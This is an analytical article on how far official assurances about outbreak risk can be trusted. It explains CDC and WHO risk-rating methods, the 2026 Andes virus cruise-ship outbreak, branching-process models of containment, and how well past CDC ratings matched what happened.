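# How reliable are official assurances that a risk will be contained, and how much weight should they get?

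## What officials mean when they say a risk is low or contained

An official assurance is a public statement by a responsible body that a hazard is not causing and will not cause widespread harm, or that someone is preventing it from doing so. Health agencies issue assurances during outbreaks, regulators issue them after accidents, and AI companies now make similar claims about their own models. Many assurances are promises of containment, which means stopping a hazard from spreading beyond the people or places it has already reached. Most are very short, such as "The risk to the public is low," and nobody can check how often they turn out right without first settling what they mean.

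US health officials described the risk to the public in several ways in May 2026, after Andes virus broke out on a cruise ship, the M/V Hondius. People normally catch hantaviruses from rodents, and Andes virus is the only one known to spread from person to person. On 6 May the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) *Statement on the M/V Hondius Cruise Ship* (2026) described the risk to the American public "at this time" as "extremely low", and CDC (2026) repeated those words on 8 May. A day later NPR's *CDC says threat of widespread outbreak of hantavirus remains low* (2026) reported a low risk of a widespread outbreak and an extremely low risk to the public, without distinguishing the two. CDC's incident manager, David Fitter, said "low" in a briefing on 13 May, according to the agency's *Transcript* (2026). Reuters' *Hantavirus risk to US public remains low, says national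 health agency* began its account of the same briefing with "very low". Brian Christine, an assistant secretary for health, said "very, very low", according to SAN's *How a changing CDC is handling the hantavirus outbreak*.

### Four different claims

The adverbs matter less than the claims underneath them. Listeners tend to hear a single message, but officials were making four:

1. The risk to the general public is low now (a present-risk claim).
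2. We will contain the outbreak (a prediction).
3. We are able to contain it (a capability claim).
4. We have no evidence of spread (an evidence claim).

A present-risk claim describes the risk on the date it is made. It would be false if an ordinary member of the public already stood a real chance of harm on that date, perhaps because the virus was circulating unnoticed. An epidemic six weeks later does not make it false. The CDC limits its statements to the present with the phrase "at this time", and UN Geneva (2026) quotes the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) using a similar qualifier, "at this stage".

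Later spread can, however, prove a prediction wrong. In the same UN report, Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO epidemiologist, said that this was "not the start of a COVID pandemic", and SAN quotes her as not anticipating "a large epidemic". Both are forecasts, but neither included a date or a number for "large". The statement about a pandemic could still be true even if an outbreak killed several hundred people in three countries.

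Officials sometimes answer a question about something else with a capability claim, a statement of what their agency can do. At the 13 May briefing, a reporter pointed out that early COVID-19 reports had also spoken of low risk. Fitter replied that this was a known virus and that "we know how to respond to it", according to CDC, but the reporter had asked how far to trust the rating. Fitter's claim would be false if the measures failed even when health workers applied them properly, or if the agency lacked the staff, tests or legal powers to apply them. It was also slightly imprecise, because American experience with native hantaviruses does not include breaking a chain of human infection. Fitter noted at another briefing two days later that those viruses do not pass from person to person, as CDC's *Transcript* (2026) shows. The claim was not tested in the United States, since the monitoring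 of passengers ended on 21 June without a US case, as CDC (2026) reported.

An evidence claim reports what a search has found, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. It stays literally true while a virus spreads undetected, and is false only if someone already has evidence of the spread. On 15 May Jay Bhattacharya, who was carrying out the CDC director's duties, announced that there were no hantavirus cases in the United States, then narrowed the claim to the virus behind the outbreak. At the same briefing, CDC recommended tests only for people with symptoms. The last passengers had left the ship five days earlier, and CDC's *Risk to the United States from the 2026 Andes Virus Outbreak* (2026) gives an incubation period of 4 to 42 days, with a median of 18. Anyone infected in the last days aboard would probably still have had no symptoms. Other countries searched more thoroughly.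 WHO (2026) reported that routine weekly testing of high-risk contacts in the Netherlands and Spain found two of three new cases in late May.

The claims are logically separate, but agencies base one on the others. When CDC rated the present risk "low" in its formal assessment of 29 May, it was already assuming that containment would work. Its reasons included the absence of confirmed US cases, the country's "high capacity" for tracing and isolation, and the expectation that those measures would stop a domestic outbreak before it grew.

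### How the CDC arrives at "low"

The CDC's risk ratings come from its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA), and *How CFA Conducts Risk Assessments* describes the procedure. In these qualitative assessments, experts rate a risk by combining how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A team of risk assessors and disease specialists first defines who is at risk, from what, where, and over what period. They then review the evidence and choose which populations to rate, always including the general population.

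For each population, the team then picks one of six levels of likelihood, from extremely low to very high, based on how many people the pathogen has reached, how infectious it is, how many people are immune, and how well the health system can limit spread. They also pick one of six levels of impact, based on severity, treatments, immunity against severe disease, and disruption to normal life. The team uses definitions to guide these choices, but the CDC describes the assignment as a "subjective assessment", in which one factor may outweigh the rest. The team then uses a fixed grid to combine the two levels into the overall rating.

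| Impact | Likelihood: extremely low | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | extremely low | very low | very low | low | low | moderate |
| Very low | very low | very low | low | low | moderate | moderate |
| Low | very low | low | low | moderate | moderate | high |
| Moderate | low | low | moderate | moderate | high | high |
| High | low | moderate | moderate | high | high | very high |
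| Very high | moderate | moderate | high | high | very high | very high |

For the general US population, CDC judged the likelihood of Andes virus infection to be extremely low and the impact moderate, which produced an overall risk rating of "low". For US residents who had been aboard the ship, it judged the likelihood to be moderate and the impact high, which produced a rating of "high".

Only one of the grid's 36 cells gives an overall risk of "extremely low", and that cell requires an extremely low impact. A virus that killed 30 to 40 percent of patients in past outbreaks, with no vaccine and no specific treatment, cannot get that rating. When officials told reporters that the risk was extremely low, they were using the formal assessment's rating for likelihood rather than overall risk. This is harmless, and perhaps even more useful, for somebody deciding whether to worry about catching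 the virus.

"Low", by contrast, fills nine cells. It covers a deadly disease that almost nobody will catch and also a trivial one that most people will catch. It is also a statement about whole populations. One line in the definition of extremely low likelihood is an expected prevalence "far less than 1%" of the population. In a country of about 340 million people, 1 percent is 3.4 million, so tens of thousands of infections could satisfy that line taken alone. (The definition also speaks of an extremely small number of people, which pulls the other way.)

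The last part is the confidence level, which can be low, moderate or high. It reflects the quality and amount of evidence, and whether different lines of evidence agree. Confidence is separate from risk, so "low risk, low confidence" means that the experts think the danger is probably small but know little about it. The CDC had high confidence in its Andes ratings, although it listed the small number of past outbreak investigations among its uncertainties. The statements of 6 and 8 May included no confidence level, so listeners could not tell whether "extremely low" was well supported or a guess.

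### How WHO does it

WHO's method has the same structure, and the CDC adapted its own partly from it. WHO's *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012), the manual behind the current procedure, splits the work into three assessments. The hazard assessment identifies what is causing the illness and what it does to people. The exposure assessment estimates how many people have been exposed and how many of those are susceptible. The context assessment covers surrounding conditions, including clinics, surveillance, climate, nutrition, local customs and politics. The team then combines likelihood and consequences on a five-by-five matrix, which WHO presents as an aid to discussion, and records how confident it is.

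The WHO manual attaches rough percentages to its likelihood words, with "unlikely" meaning 5 to 29 percent and "very unlikely" meaning under 5 percent. It also ties overall risk ratings to actions, from standard response protocols and routine control programmes for low risk to an immediate response, even outside working hours, for very high risk. The "low" that the public hears therefore began as advice to responders about how much effort to mobilise.

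*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO currently assesses risk. Assessors consider the risk to human health, the risk of spread, and the risk that control capacity will be insufficient. They rate the risk at national, regional and global level, and in the worked example the assessment takes two or three days. According to WHO's *Rapid risk assessment*, the result also helps the director-general decide whether to convene the committee that considers a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm WHO can declare over an outbreak.

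WHO and the CDC use risk scales that don't correspond to each other. In the same week, WHO rated the risk to the passengers and crew of the Hondius as moderate, while the CDC rated it as high for the Americans among them.

### Low for whom, and until when

An official risk rating depends on whose risk the agency is assessing, as the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows. WHO declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May. On 20 May it rated the risk high nationally and regionally but low globally, as Associated Press' *WHO says risk of global spread of Ebola outbreak is low* (2026) reported. Two days later, with 82 confirmed cases, it raised the national rating to very high and left the global rating unchanged, according to The Express Tribune (2026). By 13 August there were 4,566 confirmed cases and 2,128 deaths,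 and WHO (2026) still rated the risk low globally, high in neighbouring countries and very high in the Congo. A nurse in Ituri province, the centre of the outbreak, could not have used the global rating to judge the danger at work.

Readers can more easily overlook the period a rating covers. CDC's *CFA's Outbreak Response Work* describes the ratings as assessments of the "current" implications of an outbreak. A separate product, described in CDC's *Outbreak Scenario Assessments*, covers the coming weeks and months. In it, analysts lay out two or more possible courses and name indicators for telling which one is under way. Some ratings do cover a future period. In *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak*, Richard, Routledge and colleagues (2026) rated the risk to Americans low "during the next 3 months", with moderate confidence, and listed developments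 that could change the rating, such as spread to cities with international traffic. That rating can be checked in September. A rating of just "low at this time" stops applying as soon as the situation changes, and nobody announces when that happens.

Suppose 50 people in the United States carry a new virus and infections double every three days. The chance that a given resident is infected today is tiny, so officials can fairly call it "low". Thirty days later, there are about 51,000 infections. The first rating was still accurate, because it described only the risk on the day it was given and not how fast infections would grow.

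Agencies sometimes publish assessments of current and future risk together. In 2024 the CDC rated H5N1 bird flu's current risk to the public as low and its future pandemic potential as moderate (text reproduced in ESWI's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*). In 2020 ContagionLive's *CDC Prepares For Local US Coronavirus Transmission* reported that the agency was preparing the country for local transmission of COVID-19 while still calling the current risk to Americans low.

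### Terms for keeping score

Judging a long series of assurances requires a few forecasting terms, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Suppose agencies investigated 200 outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases, and 10 of them later spread widely.

The base rate is how often events of a given kind have ended in a given way. Here the base rate of wide spread is 10 in 200, or 5 percent. An official who promised containment every time, without examining any patients, would be right 95 percent of the time. A good record therefore proves little until it is compared with the base rate.

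Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an agency says wide spread is "very unlikely", in WHO's sense of the term, in each of 100 outbreaks, fewer than five should spread widely. If twelve do, the agency has been understating the risk.

Discrimination is the ability to give different ratings to cases that end differently. If 10 of the 200 outbreaks spread, an agency that gave each one a 5 percent chance of spreading would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which outbreaks to fear. Another agency might rate 20 outbreaks high and 180 low, and see 8 of the 20 spread but only 2 of the 180. This agency can tell outbreaks apart, because 40 percent of those it rated high spread, compared with about 1 percent of those it rated low.

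Its low ratings for those 2 outbreaks were false reassurances, meaning assurances followed by the harm that they ruled out or played down. The 2 outbreaks account for about 1 percent of its low ratings and 20 percent of the outbreaks that did wide harm. An agency defending its record would quote the first figure, and a critic would quote the second. A claim about present risk can be true when it is made and still be a false reassurance if it plays down the harm that follows. Over-reassurance, a different fault, is stating more confidence than the evidence supports, whatever happens next. An official who rules out any spread when the evidence supports a 90 percent chance of containment has over-reassured the public, even if the outbreak is then contained.

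A false alarm is a warning followed by no serious harm, and 12 of this agency's 20 high ratings were false alarms. The agency could try to catch the 2 dangerous outbreaks it missed by warning more readily. If it rated 60 outbreaks high, including all 10 dangerous ones, it would have no false reassurances but 50 false alarms. Some of those 50 might not be errors, because the tally also counts a warning as a false alarm when it led to a quarantine that prevented the harm.

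## What the theory of outbreaks says about when containment is possible

Officials who predict containment are predicting that a chain of infections will stop. Each infected person may infect some others or nobody. Epidemiologists can calculate how likely the chain is to stop with a simple equation, but estimating the numbers that go into it is much harder, especially in the weeks when officials first speak.

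### Chains that die out by luck

The most familiar of those numbers is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, one case leads on average to 2 more, then 4, then 8. If R is 0.5, a hundred cases lead on average to 50, then 25, and the outbreak shrinks. Epidemiologists write R0 for the value of R before anyone is immune or takes precautions. If R0 is above 1, containment means pushing R below 1 and keeping it there.

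R is an average, so it hides differences in how many others each person infects. If R is 2, ten people with the virus might infect two others each, or one might infect twenty at a wedding while the other nine infect nobody. The dispersion parameter, k, measures this unevenness, and a smaller k means that fewer people do more of the spreading.

The standard model of a young outbreak is a branching process. Each infected person draws a number of new infections at random from the same distribution, with average R and dispersion k. Each newly infected person then draws in turn, and the chain ends when everyone in a generation draws zero. Let q be the probability that a chain started by one person eventually ends without any intervention. If that person infects n others, all n of their chains must end too, which happens with probability q multiplied by itself n times. Averaging over the possible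 values of n gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. When R is 1 or less, it is the only solution between 0 and 1, so the chain is certain to die out. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the true probability that the chain dies out.

When R = 2 and k = 0.1, the solution is q = 0.89, since the bracket becomes 1 + 20 × 0.11 = 3.2, and 3.2 to the power −0.1 is 0.89. Although this virus can cause an epidemic, the chain of infection from a single imported case dies out 89 percent of the time without any intervention. But the chains from ten independent imports all die out with probability 0.89 to the tenth power, or about 0.31, so there is a 69 percent chance that at least one import causes an epidemic.

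The result depends heavily on k, as these values for R = 2 show:

| Variation between cases | Share who infect nobody | One import dies out | Ten imports all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone (Poisson) | 14% | 0.20 | about 1 in 8 million |
| k = 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| k = 0.5 | 45% | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| k = 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 0.31 |

This kind of luck can make an official's record look better than it should. In the review *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) point out that an outbreak fading out by chance is fundamentally different from one being brought under control. From outside, the two look the same. If each case infects two others on average (R = 2) and transmission varies widely between cases (k = 0.1), five imported cases in a row would all fail to start a sustained outbreak 56 percent of the time, even if nobody did anything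 to contain them.

An outbreak also quickly becomes less likely to die out by chance as cases accumulate. Once 40 people are infected, the chance that all their chains of transmission die out without control measures is about 1 percent. This calculation treats the chains as independent, which is too simple if the 40 all attend the same church. Beyond the first few cases, then, a prediction of containment has to rest on the control measures.

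### Infection before symptoms

The oldest measures are isolating people who are ill and tracing their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) worked out when these measures are enough. They found that the answer depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of infections passed on by people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them.

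If health workers isolate a fraction e of ill people the moment symptoms appear, R falls to R × (1 − e + eθ). With perfect isolation (e = 1), only the infections passed on without symptoms remain, so the average is R × θ. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R, meaning that each person infects, on average, fewer than one other before falling ill.

SARS passed this test easily. Fraser and colleagues estimated its R at 2 to 4 and its θ at below 11 percent, because patients were most infectious some 5 to 10 days after they became ill. Perfect isolation would therefore leave at most 0.44 new infections per case. For pandemic influenza, they estimated θ at 30 to 50 percent but could set only a very high upper limit on R. If both diseases had an R of 3, isolating 90 percent of ill people would reduce new infections per case to about 0.6 for SARS, which would die out,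 but only to between 1.1 and 1.65 for influenza, which would keep spreading. Contact tracing could in principle stop this growth, but influenza incubates in about two days, so tracers would usually arrive too late.

A very infectious disease can still be controllable. Smallpox had an R between 4 and 10, higher than that of SARS, but Fraser and colleagues predicted that isolation and effective contact tracing would control it because at most 20 percent of infections came before the rash. HIV spreads much less readily, but more than 80 percent of its transmission happens before symptoms, and they concluded that the same measures would have done little to control it early on.

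These are best-case figures, because the calculation assumes no delay. If patients spend three days at home before going to hospital, the infections from those days also count towards θ. In Hong Kong, delays shortened during the SARS outbreak, but delays of two days or more persisted throughout. Whether a city can contain a virus can therefore depend on how quickly patients are admitted to hospital.

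### How much tracing COVID-19 would have needed

The SARS result was partly hindsight, since that epidemic was over by 2004. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues made the calculation for COVID-19 before its outcome was known, publishing *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* on 28 February 2020. They simulated a branching process 1,000 times for each combination of assumptions, starting with 5, 20 or 40 cases. They counted an outbreak as controlled if there were no new infections between 12 and 16 weeks after the initial cases and total cases had stayed under 5,000.

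In their central scenario, R was 2.5, an outbreak began with 20 cases, 15 percent of transmission came before symptoms, and patients typically went into isolation three and a half days after falling ill. If tracers found 80 percent of infected contacts, 89 percent of outbreaks ended. When the typical delay before isolation was eight days, as in the early weeks in Wuhan, and nothing else changed, 31 percent ended. With the original delay but 10 percent of infections too mild to notice, 37 percent ended. Controlling most outbreaks required tracing under 50 percent of contacts at an R of 1.5, over 70 percent at 2.5, and over 90 percent at 3.5.

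This paper's summary says that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios, but its closing paragraph says that isolation and tracing alone would be insufficient in most plausible ones. An official could have quoted either statement. Both fit the simulations, and which one applies depends on whether a health service can actually be "highly effective". *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* (Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) reports that contact tracing early in the pandemic detected 31 percent of cases in Colombia, 53 percent in Singapore and 98 percent in South Korea.

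The figure of 15 percent also looks optimistic now. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites a later estimate, based on 40 pairs of people in which one infected the other, that between a third and a half of transmission happened before symptoms. At an R of 2.5, the break-even value of θ is 40 percent, so even instant and perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would have left R somewhere between 0.8 and 1.25, and might not have contained the outbreak. With 15 percent, the same calculation gives about 0.4, well below 1. In February 2020, a confident prediction that containment would succeed or fail would have depended heavily on a number that nobody had measured well.

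### What the equations leave out

R and θ are a rule of thumb, and they leave out much of what decides a real outbreak. Thompson and colleagues begin with three example definitions of "under control". It can mean no transmission at all within some area, the usual aim with Ebola. It can mean R below 1, which the British government aimed for with mpox in 2022–23 because it judged elimination impossible in the time available. Or it can mean keeping severe cases to a number that hospitals can manage. By that standard, COVID-19 might count as under control today in well-vaccinated countries, which is probably not what most people understand when an official promises control.

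The practical factors that affect containment depend on the pathogen, the population or the available measures. A pathogen that causes severe and distinctive symptoms is easier to contain because doctors notice the cases. Mutation can undo an early success, as when the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus drove a new surge in Britain.

The faster an outbreak grows, the more harm a delay in noticing it does. Fraser and colleagues estimate an outbreak's doubling time roughly as 0.69 times the average gap between one infection and the next, divided by R − 1. With a gap of about 23 days and an R of 2.12, the figures Marziano and colleagues used for Andes virus, cases double about every two weeks. With Hellewell's central R for COVID-19 and a gap of six days, they double in under three days. In a two-week delay, Andes virus cases would double and COVID-19 cases would grow about thirtyfold.

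Containment requires the public to cooperate, but some people cannot afford to lose their wages in quarantine, and stigma discouraged cooperation during the mpox outbreaks. Infections spread faster in cities, though doctors there may diagnose them sooner. An outbreak that a rich country can control may be uncontrollable in a poor one.

Control measures can become much less effective when cases exceed the capacity to respond. Hellewell and colleagues found that many simulated outbreaks that were eventually contained still peaked at 25 to 100 new symptomatic cases a week. If each case has 20 contacts, 100 cases leave tracers with 2,000 people to find. If they can find only 1,000, the share of contacts traced falls, R rises, and the following week is worse. "We know how to respond" is therefore a weak basis for a forecast unless it comes with figures, such as how many contacts the agency can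 trace in a week and how quickly.

### The Andes virus estimates

Andes virus is a good test of this theory because epidemiologists had studied it for three decades before it broke out on the Hondius. *"Super-Spreaders" and Person-to-Person Transmission of Andes Virus in Argentina* (Martinez, Di Paola and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-documented earlier outbreak, in the Argentine town of Epuyén. Between November 2018 and February 2019, the virus infected 34 people and killed 11. It passed from a rodent to a person only once. After that, three people with symptoms drove the spread by attending crowded social events. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, those three caused 21 of the 33 later infections. The other 31 patients therefore caused about 0.4 infections each on average.

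Once they had confirmed 18 cases, officials enforced isolation of patients and quarantine of possible contacts. The median estimate of R was 2.12 before these measures and 0.96 after them. This is good evidence that isolation and quarantine work on the virus, but R was only just below 1. At an R of 0.96 a chain of transmission dies out, but each current case leads on average to 24 more first. Epuyén had 16 more in total. It is also unclear how much of the drop was due to the measures. Martinez and colleagues say only that the measures "most likely" curtailed the spread, and when three people account for most of an outbreak, R will also fall if by chance nobody else infects many people.

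Marziano and colleagues used the Epuyén figures to estimate k at about 0.32, then simulated outbreaks that began with one infectious person in an ordinary population. Over 70 percent died out within four months without any measures. The extinction equation gives nearly the same answer, q = 0.71. If health workers isolated more than half of cases as soon as symptoms began, over 90 percent died out. That also fits the theory, since isolating 53 percent of cases brings an R of 2.12 down to 1. But with three separate introductions instead of one, and no measures, the chance that every chain dies out falls to about 36 percent.

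Other researchers reached very different values of R by counting different outbreaks. *Transmission potential of Andes virus from human to human* (Nishiura and Amemiya, 2026) covers 339 introductions of the virus into humans in Chile and Argentina, most of which led to no further case. *Characteristics and Superspreading Potential of Andes Virus Person-to-Person Transmission* (Guo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) pools 88 Argentine clusters. *Reproduction numbers of Andes virus vary according to social setting* (Amemiya and Nishiura, 2026) splits the cases by where people caught the virus.

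| Source | Cases counted | R (95% interval) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues; k from Marziano and colleagues | Epuyén, before measures | 2.12 (1.24–3.35) | 0.32 |
| Guo and colleagues | 88 clusters, Argentina | 0.74 (0.28–1.29) | 0.64 |
| Nishiura and Amemiya | 339 introductions, Chile and Argentina | 0.24 (0.18–0.34) | 0.14 |
| Amemiya and Nishiura | Households | 0.13 (0.09–0.35) | 0.29 |
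| Amemiya and Nishiura | Hospitals | 0.33 (0.01–1.27) | 0.29 |
| Amemiya and Nishiura | Other settings, such as parties and ships | 2.17 (0.37–6.90) | 0.29 |

The ninefold gap between 0.24 and 2.12 comes mostly from how the cases were selected. Researchers studied the Epuyén outbreak because it was large, whereas the lower figure is an average that includes hundreds of patients who infected nobody. The breakdown by setting suggests that each figure could be right in some circumstances, although its last row rests on only seven people who infected others. The low figures are more relevant to a member of the public who might meet one returning passenger, but the last row is a better guide for somebody sharing a dining room on the ship.

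At the low end of the range, where R is 0.24, the outbreak will end whatever the authorities do, but at the high end, where R is 2.12, an assurance that it will end holds only if health workers find and isolate people in time. The Argument's *Hantavirus incompetence*, a commentary from May 2026, describes the second case: "This is a suppressible virus, but you do have to suppress it."

### What is least known in the first weeks

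Fraser and colleagues thought that contact tracing among the first few hundred patients could provide estimates of both R and θ. Officials generally give assurances long before there are that many patients. The CDC called the risk from the Hondius outbreak "extremely low" on 6 May, four days after WHO received the first report of it. Guo and colleagues counted eight cases before that report, too few for conventional methods to estimate R reliably without contact-tracing data. Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, had all 13 cases and still could not estimate R precisely. Their estimates moved towards the upper limit they had set, whether it was 3 or 4.

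With a familiar virus, officials can estimate R from earlier outbreaks, as long as the new strain behaves like the old ones. The Argument guessed that at least one of the next hundred human-to-human hantavirus outbreaks would involve an unusually transmissible variant. A new virus has no earlier outbreaks to draw on, and early data can mislead. Officials notice large clusters but miss single cases, which makes R look too high. Mild infections also go unnoticed, which can make θ look too low.

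θ is also a moving target. As people with symptoms isolate sooner, a larger share of the remaining infections comes from people without symptoms, so a rising θ can be a sign that the measures are working. For Andes virus, Guo and colleagues found no clear evidence of spread before symptoms, and Baker and Hanage, in *The hantavirus outbreak is the warning the world needs*, add that mild cases are rare and that the long incubation period gives tracers time. Marziano and colleagues were more cautious. They left such spread out of their model, and warned that if it does occur, isolation will work less well than they calculated.

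Nobody knows what share of cases health workers will manage to isolate until they try. The number of people already infected is also unknown, and a long incubation period makes it harder to estimate, even though it helps tracers. Subedi and colleagues found the most support for three people having boarded the Hondius with silent infections, but did not consider the question settled. When they simulated a drop in transmission on day 35 of the voyage, the chance of an outbreak of five or more cases changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from noise. Many of the later cases were probably already incubating by then. An official speaking that day could have known R, k and θ exactly and still not have known how many chains of transmission had to be stopped.

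## Official risk ratings compared with what happened

Officials usually speak before anyone has measured R, θ or the number of people infected, so their record is an important guide to how far to trust them. People mostly remember the failures. In June 2003, as the SARS epidemic was ending, WHO published an update predicting that "should SARS return, it will not do so with a vengeance". It gave five reasons, including that governments would disclose a new outbreak quickly and that they now knew how to interrupt transmission. Carlson, Boyce and colleagues (2023), in *The World Health Organization’s Disease Outbreak News*, observe that the five reasons match almost perfectly the failures that did the most damage early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The example is damning, but it comes from only one report out of 2,789.

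### How often an outbreak becomes a global emergency

Those 2,789 reports make up the Disease Outbreak News, WHO's public series of outbreak notices, from 1996 to 2019. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) added 242 more for 2020 to 2023. From 1996 to 2023, WHO declared seven public health emergencies of international concern: influenza in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, Ebola again in 2019, COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022. Seven emergencies in 3,031 reports is one for every 433, or 0.23 percent.

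That is too low to use as a base rate. WHO could not declare such emergencies until June 2007, and only about 1,700 of the reports came after that date, assuming the series' average of 116 a year. More importantly, the number of reports per outbreak varies widely. WHO published 118 reports about SARS and 316 about MERS, a related coronavirus that never became a global emergency, but only nine about COVID-19.

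*Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts reports as separate outbreaks. It describes 3,013 "outbreak events", excluding COVID-19, and lists SARS as 123 outbreaks with 306,203 cases, although the epidemic infected only about 8,000 people. Its Ebola total is 226,701 cases, about eight times the size of the largest Ebola epidemic on record, because each new report repeated the cases from the one before.

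The number of separate outbreaks is uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated. Carlson and colleagues found that 14 reports of unexplained haemorrhagic fever described eight events, or 1.75 reports per event. At that ratio, the 1,700 reports since 2007 would cover about 970 outbreaks, and 0.7 percent of them would have become global emergencies. At ten reports per outbreak, there would be 170 outbreaks, and 4 percent would have become emergencies. The base rate for outbreaks that WHO reports is probably between 0.7 and 4 percent.

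The figure must be lower for outbreaks in general, since WHO tends to report the worrying ones and many small ones go unnoticed. Carlson and colleagues cite an estimate that at least half of all Ebola outbreaks escaped detection or reporting. Reporting also varies by country: Egypt appears in 115 reports and neighbouring Libya in none.

Emergency declarations are also an imprecise measure of harm, since only two of the seven, influenza in 2009 and COVID-19, infected a large share of the world's population. Counting just those two, the range falls to between 0.2 and 1.2 percent. An official who responded to every WHO report by predicting that the outbreak would not become a pandemic would be right about 99 times in 100 without examining any evidence.

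### Eight American ratings

The CDC's assessments are easier to check because each one gives a date, a population and a confidence level. The CDC lists eight outbreak risk assessments published since 2024.

| Outbreak | Date of rating | Risk to US public | Confidence | Other group rated | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clade I mpox, central and eastern Africa | 30 Aug 2024 | Low | Low | Men who have sex with men and have several partners, and their partners: low to moderate | One travel-related case in 2024; signs of local spread in October 2025 |
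| Marburg, Rwanda | 21 Oct 2024 | Low | Moderate | None | No known cases; outbreak over 20 Dec 2024 |
| Sudan virus, Uganda | 19 Feb 2025 | Low | Moderate | None | No known cases; outbreak over 26 Apr 2025 |
| H5N1 bird flu, United States | 28 Feb 2025 | Low | Moderate | People exposed to infected animals: moderate to high | No reported spread between people by 28 May 2026 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 16 Sept 2025 | Low | Moderate | None | No known cases; outbreak over 1 Dec 2025 |
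| Marburg, Ethiopia | 26 Nov 2025 | Low | Moderate | None | No cases reported outside Ethiopia by 22 Dec 2025 |
| Andes virus, cruise ship | 29 May 2026 | Low | High | US residents who had been aboard: high | No cases by the end of monitoring on 21 June |
| Bundibugyo virus (a type of Ebola), DR Congo and Uganda | 5 June 2026 | Low | Moderate | None | No cases by mid-July |

None of the eight low ratings has so far preceded wide harm in the United States, but they are not eight independent successes, because five concern filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg, and rest largely on one argument. In *Risk to the United States from the Marburg Virus Outbreak in Rwanda* (2024), CDC expected American hospitals and contact tracers to stop an imported outbreak before it grew, partly because patients are unlikely to infect anyone before they have symptoms. CDC used nearly the same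 words in *Risk to the United States from the Ebola Virus Disease outbreak* (2025) and in its assessment of Ethiopia's first Marburg outbreak (CDC, 2025). *Risk to the United States from the Sudan Virus Disease Outbreak* (CDC, 2025) also gave the same rating and confidence level.

The argument is good. Richard and colleagues note that American hospitals have treated only 11 people with Ebola disease, all during the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, and that the virus spread to two health workers but never into the community. Still, five correct ratings based on this argument mostly confirm one fact about one family of viruses, and are little evidence of how accurately the CDC would rate a new respiratory virus.

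For these five outbreaks, "low" was also the most reassuring rating the CDC's grid allowed. The agency judged the impact of each disease to be high, and high impact combined with the lowest possible likelihood gives a rating of "low". A filovirus outbreak that was almost over would therefore have received the same overall rating as one that had just reached a remote village.

CDC's *Monkeypox Rapid Risk Assessment* (2024) raised the agency's mpox risk rating for the public from very low to low and cut its confidence in the rating from moderate to low, because the agency did not know why clade I, the more severe form of the virus, was spreading in Africa. The rating covered infections during 2024, and it held for that period. Of the 2,803 mpox cases the United States reported that year, one was a clade I case, in a traveller, according to HealthDay's *CDC Characterizes Changing Epidemiology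 of Mpox Infection* (2026).

Ten months after that period ended, California health officials confirmed clade I infections in three unrelated people who had not travelled, which suggested that the virus was spreading locally. No large epidemic followed, and reported mpox cases of all types were back at background levels by December 2025, according to *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance*, although CDC (2026) expected further clade I cases in Europe and the United States. The only rating that the CDC had issued with low confidence was thus the only one followed by apparent local spread of an imported virus. One case is not enough to establish a pattern, but the confidence level did vary between outbreaks, whereas the rating for the public was the same all eight times.

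CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) gave a higher rating to people who handle animals than to other people. Of the 70 Americans with confirmed infections by then, 67 had caught the virus by handling animals. The CDC knew this when it set the ratings, so the ratings described the pattern rather than predicting it. Since then, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026) has reported no spread between people.

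None of the 25 people monitored in the United States became a case, but this is only weak evidence that the "high" rating for the cruise passengers was a false alarm. If each person had a 5 percent chance of infection, roughly the rate CDC gives for household contacts in past outbreaks, there would be a 28 percent chance that none of them would be infected.

The table also leaves out the first risk ratings the public heard. CDC (2026) called the risk to Americans from the Bundibugyo outbreak low on 17 May, 19 days before it published the assessment supporting that rating. For Andes virus, the gap was 23 days.

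### Why a high hit rate proves little

Eight ratings are too few to distinguish a very good agency from a mediocre one. If an agency's low ratings were falsely reassuring 30 percent of the time, it would still get all eight right about 6 percent of the time. With a failure rate of 5 percent, it would do so about 66 percent of the time.

More ratings would not solve the problem if they were all the same. If 2 of 100 outbreaks escape control, an agency that rates all 100 "low" is right 98 times without distinguishing the dangerous outbreaks from the rest. An agency that rates 10 of them "high", including both dangerous ones, is right only 92 times because of its 8 false alarms, but it is the only one of the two that gives people a reason to prepare.

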